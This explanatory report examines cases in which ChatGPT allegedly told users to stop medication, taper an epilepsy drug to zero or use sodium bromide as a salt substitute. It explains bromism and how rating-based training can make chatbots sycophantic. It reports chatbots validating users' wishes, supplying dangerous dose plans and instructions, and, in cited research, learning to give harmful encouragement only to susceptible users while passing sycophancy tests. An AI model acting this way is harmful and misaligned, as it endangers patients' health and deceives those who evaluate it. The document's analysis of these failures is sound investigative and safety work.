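# Chatbots advising users to stop medication, change drug doses or take harmful substitutes

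## The cases, and how far each one is established

A chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask it about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Since 2025, patients, relatives, doctors and journalists have described people who stopped a prescribed drug, changed its dose or swallowed something harmful after consulting a chatbot. The table gives the six main cases, including two in which the person died.

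| Person | Advice | Chatbot | Outcome | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed man, 60 (the bromide patient) | Bromide can replace chloride (exact wording lost) | ChatGPT, version 3.5 or 4.0 | Paranoia and hallucinations; three weeks in hospital; recovery | Medical case report |
| Eugene Torres, 42 | Give up anxiety and sleeping pills | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Came to believe that he lived in a simulation; the belief later lifted | Press interview, with quoted messages |
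| Bowen Wan, 31 | A day-by-day schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug to nothing | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Death in February 2026 | Full chat log, postmortem findings, court complaint |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Allegedly, to take the sedative Xanax against nausea from kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Death in May 2025 | Court complaint, toxicology report |
| David Rosenthal, 39 | Allegedly, that he had every right to stop a mood stabiliser | ChatGPT | Several weeks in hospital in 2025, partly against his will | Court complaint |
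| Unnamed woman with schizophrenia | That she did not have schizophrenia | ChatGPT | Stopped her drugs; strange behaviour and aggressive messages | Her sister's account to a magazine |

All six cases involved ChatGPT, which probably reflects its popularity and the attention of reporters and lawyers more than any difference between products. Six cases also can't establish a rate of harm. Frances and Ramos searched journals and news reports for *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They call their survey "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored chatbot harms systematically. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) quotes researchers at Binghamton University, who point out that when a chatbot's guidance causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". A case comes to light only if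 a patient volunteers it, a doctor asks, or a family gets into the account.

### Three acts and four degrees of advice

The advice to Torres, to Rosenthal and to the woman with schizophrenia concerned stopping a drug. Wan changed a dose, taking less and less lamotrigine, the drug meant to control her seizures, until she took none. Doctors also use such stepwise reductions, called tapers, so the method alone cannot be at fault in her case. The bromide patient substituted sodium bromide for table salt. Nelson's case fits the substitute category only loosely, because the Xanax replaced no medicine of his. According to his parents, he took it as a remedy, on top of what was already in his body. Stopping, changing and substituting are worth distinguishing because they injure people in different ways and over different lengths of time.

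The replies also differ in how far they go toward telling the user to make a change, which headlines tend to obscure. In an invented example, a man types that his blood-pressure tablets make him tired. The chatbot can *mention* an option: "Some people with your condition manage without tablets." It can *approve* of what he seems to want: "If they make you feel this bad, stopping makes sense." It can supply a *plan*, such as a calendar for reducing his dose to zero. Or it can *instruct* him: "Don't take tonight's tablet." Any of these replies may include a warning, but a warning doesn't change which of the four it is. Nelson's parents concede in their complaint, Gizmodo reports, that ChatGPT warned him about mixing drugs like Xanax with opioids or other sedatives, but they allege that it also gave him doses.

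On this scale, the bromide patient probably got no more than a mention. Rosenthal got approval and the offer of a plan, according to his lawyers. Wan certainly got a plan, and near the end ChatGPT went further and gave her an instruction. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of The New York Times' investigation, reports that when she was already off the drug and asked whether she should resume it and come off more slowly, ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. The advice to Torres was also an instruction, at least as the journalist Noor Al-Sibai summarises it in *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*.

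### How a chatbot produces a reply

These cases are hard to establish partly because of how the technology works. Software first cuts the text of a conversation into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The language model is a very large mathematical function that takes those tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* describes the model as a "highly trained autofill text prediction machine", which is crude but right about the basic operation. Prediction alone does not include consulting a patient's file or checking a dose against a reference book, though a company can connect the model to tools that do these things.

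The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. This makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of information, but doesn't particularly incline it to be useful. Next, people compare or rate alternative replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people rate highly. Because no company could hire enough people to judge every reply, developers often train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its scores to adjust the first.

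Raters judge a reply when they read it and never learn whether it helped the user a month later. People also like to hear that they are right. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users experienced psychotic episodes after following harmful advice from the chatbot*, OpenAI acknowledged that earlier updates had made ChatGPT more likely to agree with users.

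Context is the earlier messages and stored notes that the model reads before it writes its next reply. The model itself ordinarily carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the product sends it the conversation again with each new message. Many products also store notes from past conversations and insert them into later ones, so a remark can shape an answer months later. Futurism describes a lawsuit with transcripts in which ChatGPT told a user named Jacquez, within a day of an upgrade to its memory, that it was a spiritual being called "Amari". The timing suggests that the upgrade may have been responsible, but timing alone is weak evidence.

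Nobody can recover a lost reply by asking the question again, because chance and context may change the answer, even for the same person. The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's death.

### Four links from a reply to an injury

Anyone who claims that a chatbot's advice injured somebody is claiming four things at once:

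1. The chatbot produced the advice in question.
2. The person acted because of it, and would otherwise not have acted, or not in that way.
3. The act changed the body: a drug's level fell, or a poison built up.
4. That change caused the harm.

The claim fails if any one of these four is false, and they need different kinds of evidence. A blood test, for example, can provide evidence of the patient's physical condition but not of why he acted as he did.

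In four of the six cases, all or much of the harm was a state of mind, which makes the last link harder to establish. Psychosis is a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. A study of ChatGPT's replies, reported by The Washington Times (2026), used five kinds of symptom: unusual thought content, suspiciousness, grandiosity, disturbances of perception and disorganised communication. A delusion is narrower than psychosis. It is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that other members of their culture or religion do not share. Press reports use both words more loosely than psychiatrists do. For instance, *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says that the delusion of a New York accountant, recognisably Torres, lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. A belief that gives way to questioning is a borderline case under the clinical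 definition.

Mental illness can also come before the chatbot use. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night and stop taking his medication because he is already ill, but to his family it can look as if the chatbot made him ill. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), four San Francisco psychiatrists who published a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness made worse.

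### What each kind of record can establish

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a medical case report, an account of one patient by the doctors who treated him. It comes close to establishing that he had bromide poisoning and that this caused his symptoms. His bromide level was more than two hundred times the top of the normal range, and his symptoms improved under treatment after he stopped taking bromide. The evidence for what ChatGPT told him is weaker. His doctors had no conversation log, and they admit that they will never know with certainty what he read. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide. This makes his story plausible but can't confirm it, because ChatGPT's replies vary with chance and context. His reasons for taking bromide come from his own account, which includes his college studies in nutrition and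 his wish to experiment on himself as well as ChatGPT.

A full chat log has the opposite profile. It fixes the wording and the order of events, and it includes the warnings and the dull days that a selection would leave out. Teddy Rosenbluth investigated Wan's case for The New York Times, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The newspaper obtained her complete record, more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 to February 2026. Only a complete record allows a count like the one that City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* passes on from the Times: she voiced concern about the taper at least 158 times. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which a reader may want to know, though it hardly bears on whether messages exist.)

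Still, the chat log records only what Wan typed, so the evidence that she actually took less of the drug comes from other sources. Her father recalls in The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy* that she told him by phone she was slicing her tablets with a pill cutter. According to the complaint's figures, reported in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death after epilepsy* (2026), a postmortem test put her lamotrigine level at about a fifth of the lower end of the therapeutic range. This makes hers the best documented of the six cases, but two questions remain.

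One open question is whether she would have reduced the drug without ChatGPT. Her father knew that she had tinkered with her medicines before, and she had her own motive, because she was about to lose her job and feared that lamotrigine was slowing her speech. But the schedule and much of the reassurance that kept her on it came from ChatGPT, so the most defensible claim is that the chatbot changed how and how far she acted. The other question is whether the lower dose caused her death. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), which doesn't establish how much the reduction contributed, and she had had seizures despite treatment before. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that he would not have considered tapering her off the drug given her history. His view is good evidence that the advice was bad, but it is harder for anyone to know whether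 she would be alive on the full dose.

A plaintiff's lawyers open a lawsuit with a complaint, which they write to win and which nobody has tested when they file it. No court has ruled on the allegations in Wan's case, and The National Law Review cautions that a harmful outcome does not by itself establish legal responsibility. A complaint may quote genuine messages, but lawyers choose which ones to quote and where each quotation starts and ends. In the Rosenthal suit, the sentence about stopping the mood stabiliser reads "every right to ... stop" as CBS News prints it, and the missing words might be trivial or might add a condition. Because lawyers write complaints to win, their concessions deserve more trust than their assertions, and Rosenthal's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

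Outside evidence can make part of a complaint more than an allegation. Nelson's parents filed their complaint in San Francisco on 12 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). They claim that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day of the overdose, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). A toxicology report attributes his death to a mix of alcohol, Xanax and kratom that probably stopped his breathing. That is about as strong as evidence gets for the last two links, but it doesn't support the first two, which depend on the messages his parents' lawyers have put forward. The quoted recommendation also doesn't include the alcohol found in the toxicology report. If the case continues, the court may see the full log.

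An interview with the person concerned is often the best available evidence of motive, since nobody else was there when he decided. But hindsight can distort his account, and a man who has come out of a delusion is also explaining choices he made in a state of mind he no longer shares. Reporters can check such an account against documents. Kashmir Hill, who told Torres's story in The New York Times, quoted ChatGPT's messages to him, including "This world wasn't built for you", which Longreads (2025) reproduces. The messages show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what giving up the pills did to his body or whether he already believed in the simulation when the advice came. If he did, the delusion came before any change in his medicines and led to it, though the change could have contributed to the delusion afterwards.

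Relatives can describe visible changes well because they know what the person was like before, but they usually know only what the person tells them about the conversation. A mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions or paranoia, including hers. The sister of the woman with schizophrenia told Al-Sibai's magazine that the woman had stopped her drugs and that ChatGPT "confirms with her that she doesn't have schizophrenia". The magazine does not quote the sister as saying she saw a message about stopping medication. Two months later, Psychiatric Times described a woman whom ChatGPT had persuaded "that she should stop taking medication", and listed Al-Sibai's article among its references.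 The claim had changed from ChatGPT affirming a belief to ChatGPT advising her to act, although no new witness had come forward.

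## How sodium bromide came to replace table salt, and what it did

Table salt is sodium chloride, and most health advice about it concerns the sodium. While reading about the harm salt can do, the bromide patient was surprised to find nothing on cutting down chloride, so he decided to remove it from his own diet as an experiment. He ordered sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* notes that the body needs chloride to keep blood volume and blood pressure healthy.

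Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published his case in August 2025 as "A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence", in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He came to the emergency department believing that a neighbour was poisoning him. He mentioned no medicines or supplements, perhaps because he did not count a salt substitute as either. His physical examination was normal but his blood tests were not, so the hospital admitted him to monitor and correct his electrolytes, the charged particles dissolved in the blood.

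He was very thirsty but distrusted the water the staff offered him. Within a day he was hearing and seeing things that were not there, and he tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily for "grave disability", a legal ground for holding people whose mental state leaves them unable to look after themselves. They gave him intravenous fluids and risperidone, an antipsychotic drug. As his mind cleared, he told them about the salt experiment, ChatGPT and his recent symptoms, including acne, small red growths on the skin, tiredness, sleeplessness and slight unsteadiness. The doctors tapered him off risperidone before he went home, and two weeks later he was still stable without it.

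### The question that nobody asked

After learning about ChatGPT's part in this, the doctors asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The standard answer in chemistry is bromide, because bromine sits directly below chlorine in the periodic table and both form ions (charged atoms) with a single negative charge and a similar size. Sodium bromide is therefore an obvious candidate for anyone who needs a salt like sodium chloride but without the chloride. A replacement in food must also be safe to eat every day, which bromide is not, but the doctors did not mention eating in their question.

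If the man asked something similar, the failure probably happened as follows. He wanted the substitute for his meals but didn't say so. The model computed a likely continuation of the words it had, and in the writing used to train such models, replacing chloride is mostly a chemistry topic. It therefore listed chemically related substances. It didn't ask what the substitute was for, or if it did, the question didn't stop him, so he took a statement about salts as a statement about diet. This could happen without sycophancy, since someone with no wish to give up chloride could have received the same reply.

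The chatbot's reply to the doctors said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning. Nor did the chatbot ask why they wanted to know, as they presume a medical professional would have done. They add that a medical expert would hardly have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a substitute for table salt. That comparison is a little unfair to the chatbot, because the imagined patient has said what the substitute is for, and the doctors apparently had not. A fairer test would be to ask a physician the same question without that context. Most physicians would presumably still ask what the substitute was for, so the chatbot can be criticized for failing to ask rather than for getting the facts wrong.

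A journalist repeated the experiment on a later version of ChatGPT, after OpenAI had retired version 3.5. *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, published by the technology site 404 Media, describes how its reporter asked ChatGPT on the morning of 7 August 2025 what chloride can be replaced with. ChatGPT again suggested sodium bromide, as one of the related salts that can often replace sodium chloride, but this time it then asked the reporter a question. That is an improvement if the user answers before acting, but a user who already has the name of a substance may not bother to answer.

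Neither trial shows what ChatGPT would have written to somebody who mentioned his diet. Offering bromide to such a person would be a much more serious error. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later retelling, reports that the doctors asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet, but in their own account they asked only what can replace chloride. Without the man's chat log, nobody can tell whether he mentioned food. The doctors even had to infer which version of ChatGPT he used from the timing of events.

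In the case report, the sentence about what the man had read on ChatGPT ends with "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". This could be his recollection of the reply or the doctors' guess at what it meant. Live Science takes it as the doctors' comment. If it was his recollection, he had some indication that the swap was not meant for food and went ahead anyway, so he bears more of the responsibility. If the doctors added it, he may have seen no purpose stated. Under either reading, ChatGPT did not tell him that bromide was safe to eat. That claim comes from Gizmodo's *Man follows diet advice from ChatGPT ends up with psychosis*, which says he "was apparently told that chloride could be safely swapped with bromide". The word "safely" implies that ChatGPT approved the swap rather than only mentioning it.

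*Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (The Mining Journal, 2025) puts much of the burden of supplying the missing purpose on the user, who must "present questions in the right context" and judge the answer critically. This is sensible advice for its writer, a health columnist who uses ChatGPT on difficult medical problems and has the training to notice a strange reply, but it helps a layman less. He would have to know that bromide is harmful to eat to see that the purpose changes the answer, and then he wouldn't need the warning. A chatbot can easily ask about the purpose, which a textbook can't do and a search engine usually doesn't. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to service terms under which the product is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. As far as anyone knows, the man wasn't trying to diagnose or treat anything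 and only wanted to change what he put on his food.

ChatGPT's contribution was therefore narrow but important. The wish to eliminate chloride was his own, and on his account the name of the substitute came from the chatbot. He might have found bromide in a chemistry book or by looking at a periodic table. After that he met no further obstacle, because anyone could order it. (404 Media calls sodium bromide a controlled substance, which is a mistake.)

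### An old poison

A nineteenth-century doctor might have recognised his condition sooner. Physicians then prescribed bromide salts for epilepsy and as sedatives, and manufacturers later sold them to the public for headaches, upset stomachs and nerves. Long use could cause bromism, a chronic poisoning that is easy to mistake for mental illness. *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, a medical article from that period, describes a man with epilepsy who had taken potassium bromide for some months and whose physician thought the patient was going insane. He arrived at an asylum violently manic, and its officers diagnosed general paralysis of the insane, a grave brain disease. He stopped taking the bromide, received proper treatment and was well enough to go home after thirteen days.

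Limited evidence supports the often repeated claim that bromism once accounted for up to 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) reports that up to 8 per cent of these patients had raised bromide in their blood, but some of them may have been taking bromide as a sedative because they were already ill. In *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Sharon Packer gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent and concedes that good documentation is hard to find.

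Bromism became rare after US regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, but it still occurs. Recent patients got bromide from dietary supplements, sedatives sold abroad or large amounts of certain cough medicines. Packer describes a patient of her own, an older man with diabetes who drank several bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy that then contained bromide. He attacked a young doctor because he mistook a portable X-ray machine for the start of an alien invasion. No person or computer had given him bad advice. He was diagnosed only when his wife took the blue bottle out of her handbag.

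Bromide affects the brain because it can take chloride's place there. Chloride passes through channels in the membranes of nerve cells, and when negative ions flow in, the cell becomes less likely to fire. *Bromide*, a review of its use against seizures, explains that bromide moves through these channels more readily than chloride and so strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. This accounts for the sedation and the protection against seizures. The psychotic effects, including voices and visions, are less well understood, and this mechanism doesn't obviously explain them. Other explanations in the medical literature include disturbed blood flow in the brain and damage to cells of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Such damage would fit the man's unsteadiness.

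His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, or 21 millimoles (a millimole is a fixed number of particles, so ions of different weights can be compared). According to a data sheet from the British laboratory service SAS Centre, toxicity can first appear at as little as 5 millimoles per litre, and levels above 35 can cause coma and death. *Bromide Ion*, IPCS INCHEM's safety evaluation of bromide residues in food, describes healthy volunteers who took measured doses of bromide every day for about as long as he did. Average levels in the highest-dose groups ended between 4 and 8 millimoles per litre, and the volunteers showed little beyond occasional nausea and slight changes in recordings of brain activity. His level was more than two and a half times the highest of those averages. But individuals differ, and his level was only a little above the range that the SAS Centre cites for patients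 treated with bromide.

### How a daily amount builds up

A single dose of sodium bromide does not explain such a level, but daily doses build up because the body clears bromide slowly. Its half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, is about 285 hours, or twelve days, according to *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority.

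Suppose someone takes in one unit a day. With a half-life of twelve days, the body removes about 5.6 per cent of its store daily. At first this is far less than the intake, so the store grows. The daily loss grows with it, until it equals the intake when the store reaches 1 ÷ 0.056, or about 18 units. The table compares this with a half-life of thirty days, the upper end of the human range in the British government's *Bromine toxicological overview*.

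| Day | Units in the body, half-life 12 days | Units in the body, half-life 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 30 | 15 | 22 |
| 60 | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 18 | 38 |
| Eventual ceiling | 18 | 44 |

After three months, a person can therefore carry eighteen or even thirty-eight times their daily intake without ever having increased it. The effects need not begin on any particular day, which makes it harder to connect them with the new salt. *What Happens to All the Bromides?*, a report from 1897, describes how a Dr Laubenheimer examined the urine and faeces of patients with epilepsy and found that they retained large quantities of bromide before excretion caught up with intake. He put the delay at two to three weeks, while the SAS Centre now puts it at six to eight.

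Bromide's half-life depends on how much chloride is present. The kidneys filter both ions out of the blood and then return most of each, but the two compete for the same route back. The more chloride there is, the less bromide returns to the blood and the more leaves in the urine. In an experiment that IPCS INCHEM summarises, researchers fed rats bromide for three weeks and then gave them different amounts of chloride. The half-life was 2.5 days in the rats given the most chloride and 25 days in those given the least. Rats on a low-chloride diet also accumulated about ten times as much bromide from the same feed, and it was about ten times as toxic to them.

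The factor of ten can't be assumed to hold in people, but Bennekou and colleagues note that the direction is the same. They also describe a Tibetan mastiff that had been taking bromide for epilepsy with good results. After its owner switched it to a food with roughly half the chloride, the dog began to stagger and fall, though its bromide dose had not changed.

This made the man's experiment more dangerous than adding bromide to an ordinary diet. He was trying to eliminate chloride, and the less of it he ate, the more slowly his kidneys would have cleared the bromide. His doctors did not measure how much chloride he still got from other food, so the size of the effect in his case is unknown.

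The treatment works by the same competition in reverse. Hospitals treat bromism with normal saline, a solution of sodium chloride in water, so the salt he had been avoiding helped him recover. According to Rayamajhi and colleagues, saline together with a drug that increases urine output can bring bromide's half-life below three days. With a half-life of twelve days, a level of 21 millimoles per litre would fall only to about 6 over a three-week hospital stay, which is still within the toxic range. With a half-life of three days, it would fall below 0.2.

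### Why the chloride reading was high

The first clue to the poisoning was a calculation that gave an impossible-looking result. Blood as a whole is electrically neutral, so its positive and negative charges balance. Sodium carries most of the positive charge, and chloride and bicarbonate carry most of the negative. The routine calculation leaves out several minor ions, of which the negative ones normally outweigh the positive. Subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium therefore leaves a small positive remainder, the anion gap. In the man's case, in millimoles per litre:

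sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

Of the three numbers behind the result, the chloride was wrong. *Diagnostic dilemma* instead attributes the result to an overall excess of negative charge in his blood, but blood doesn't carry a surplus of charge on anything like this scale. Most hospital laboratories measure chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor whose membrane is meant to respond to one kind of ion. The membrane also responds to bromide, and more strongly, so a bromide ion can raise the reading more than a chloride ion would. The doctors checked two other possible causes of a falsely high reading, aspirin-like drugs and fats in the blood, and found normal levels of both. After consulting the poison control service, they settled on bromism as the most likely explanation, and a separate test that can tell bromide from chloride confirmed it.

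His true chloride can be roughly estimated from the other results. If his real anion gap was about 10, an ordinary value, then subtracting that and his bicarbonate of 36 from his sodium of 141 leaves 95 for chloride and bromide together. Bromide made up 21 of that, so chloride was about 74, far below the normal range of 98 to 108. The electrode's chloride reading would then have been about 52 too high, or roughly two and a half for every bromide ion. This assumes that the measured bromide level was close to the level in his blood when the other tests were done. His doctors attributed part of his raised bicarbonate to a shortage of chloride, which supports the estimate.

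The laboratory reported high chloride, but the man's true level was probably low. This reconciles the case report with Packer's article, which lists "lowered chlorine levels" among his laboratory findings. Packer correctly describes the same misreading in her own patient. She is less accurate about the order of events when she writes that the man's results did not point to bromism until his exposure became known. By the doctors' account, they suspected bromism from the blood tests, and he told them about the sodium bromide later, when he had improved.

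The size of the error varies from one instrument to another, so a doctor can't simply subtract it. Rayamajhi and colleagues had an 82-year-old patient whose chloride measured 135 by electrode and 103 by a colour-based method at the same time. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* gives a common rule of thumb that 5 units of bromide add 20 to an electrode's chloride reading. For the patient who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, that would mean a true chloride of 42, which is hardly credible. *Elevated serum levels of bromine do not always indicate pseudohyperchloremia* (Ito, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2010) tested four types of electrode machine with different amounts of chloride and bromide. As its title warns, high bromide doesn't always produce a falsely high chloride reading, so a hospital whose machine doesn't show the rise could miss a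 case like this one.

### Was he already unwell?

The man had no psychiatric history on record, but some details suggest his troubles may have begun before he took bromide. He followed an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and distilled his own water at home. The doctors found that he was low in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. They attributed his low phosphate to refeeding syndrome, a disturbance that occurs when a malnourished person starts eating properly again. Packer thinks any psychiatrist would ask about earlier paranoid tendencies or orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating.

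The question is fair, but she supports it with a detail that is not in the case report, that he distilled the water because he feared contamination. The report gives neither a reason for the distilling nor a date when it began. The date matters because a habit that began during the three months of bromide could be an effect of the poisoning rather than a sign of earlier illness. His diet is better evidence of earlier illness, since deficiencies of several vitamins usually take a long time to develop. A B12 deficiency can itself disturb the mind, so malnutrition may also have contributed to his symptoms.

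Bromide remains the most likely main cause of the psychosis. His bromide level was high enough to cause it, and the skin changes, thirst and unsteadiness fit. His recovery is somewhat hard to interpret because he cleared the bromide, took an antipsychotic and ate better in the same three weeks. He stayed well after stopping risperidone, which counts against a lasting psychotic illness, although two weeks is a short time to watch. As Packer says, people do not need a previous psychiatric condition to develop bromism. An existing preoccupation with purity in food and water would be more relevant to why he wanted to eliminate chloride and why a remark about salts was enough to make him order sodium bromide.

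## Why chatbots approve of a wish to stop a drug

The bromide patient may never have told ChatGPT what he wanted a substitute for, but David Rosenthal allegedly told it that he was not going to take a mood stabiliser his doctor had recently prescribed. According to the complaint his lawyers filed against OpenAI in October 2026, ChatGPT answered that he had every right to stop, and offered to help him wean himself off the drug, which treats swings between depression and mania. Rosenthal, a Washington man, has a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a history of depression and bipolar behaviour. CBS News reports that he started using ChatGPT in June 2025 for help writing poetry and soon relied on it for medical advice and emotional support.

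In July he asked whether he could take an antihistamine after his stimulant. ChatGPT allegedly answered that the two had no dangerous interactions and that he could take a tablet straight away, although the label described it as a sleep aid. The complaint argues that a reasonable product would have declined such questions and sent him to his doctor. It concedes that ChatGPT sometimes told him to follow his doctor's orders, while still advising him on which drugs to take. Any explanation of the approval also has to account for those occasions, which a simple bias against medicine would not have produced.

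### How ratings can favour approval

The usual explanation is the stage of training that relies on people's ratings, known as training on human feedback. In its textbook form, the model that predicts the ratings, or preference model, gives every reply a score, r. The scores have to predict raters' choices between pairs of replies through this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

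Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance rises as A's score pulls ahead. Developers adjust the scores until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score of its replies − β × distance from the original model

The second term keeps the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Developers choose β, and a smaller β lets training for high scores move the chatbot further from its original behavior.

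Suppose that a user types "I want to stop my mood stabiliser" and that the chatbot has only two possible replies:

- Reply A: "You know your own body best. If it isn't helping, stopping makes sense, and I'm here for you."
- Reply B: "What has made you want to stop? Your illness could come back, so please talk to your doctor before you change anything."

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, its score must exceed B's by the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. The table assumes the chatbot wrote A one time in five before training.

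| Stage | Share of approving replies (A) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| After light training (β = 1) | 27% |
| After heavier training (β = 0.2) | 65% |
| After heavier training, if relapses counted | 13% |

These numbers are invented to show how a modest preference among raters can turn an occasional reply into the usual one. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which somebody followed the readers for several months, found ten more relapses per hundred among those who got A, and took 5 points off for each. The average deduction of 0.5 would outweigh A's lead of 0.41. In ordinary training nobody collects these outcomes, and a user may click thumbs-up on the evening he decides to stop the drug, weeks before he falls ill.

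The result depends on who the sixty raters are. A psychiatrist would presumably choose B without needing to see whether anyone relapsed, so a panel of psychiatrists would train the chatbot in the opposite direction. A user's thumbs-up is more likely to reward agreement than a paid rater's choice, because the user wants to stop the drug and the paid rater has no personal stake in the answer.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

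OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong. The model was flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

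OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and it reports no trial in which engineers removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. But the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible than a defence would be.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' judgement. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people were pleased at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

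Neither post gives an example involving medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a similar case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it wrote them. ChatGPT approved of a dangerous practice, though the user had explicitly asked for approval.

The update can't explain what ChatGPT told Rosenthal, because he started using ChatGPT more than a month after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. OpenAI says it generally trains its models partly on rated replies, so the restored version could have had a milder form of the same fault. Users kept complaining about sycophancy. For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user said ChatGPT had endorsed every suspicion he had about a colleague,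 when he was reading too much into things. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so their collection can't show how common it was.

### Whether approval earns better ratings

Researchers had seen the danger before OpenAI's update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on models that are now old and small, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. A second model played the user and rated the first model's replies. The researchers trained the first model on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as their therapist about a temptation and rated it highly if it supported them. One of these users was recovering from addiction. Within a few cycles, the chatbot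 was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

The chatbot's learning to approve isn't very surprising, since the researchers had built users who rewarded approval. In a later version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from what it read about them, and it encouraged only those. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. Mixing in conventional safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to change its behaviour. A company could therefore get good results on the usual tests from a chatbot that gives its worst advice to the people most likely to follow it.

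Another of their settings is closer to stopping a drug. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but stopping a drug can follow a similar pattern. A man whose tablets made him tired may feel better during his first days without them and thank the chatbot for its support. Delaying his rating by a few days to avoid a hasty judgment would then still reward the bad advice.

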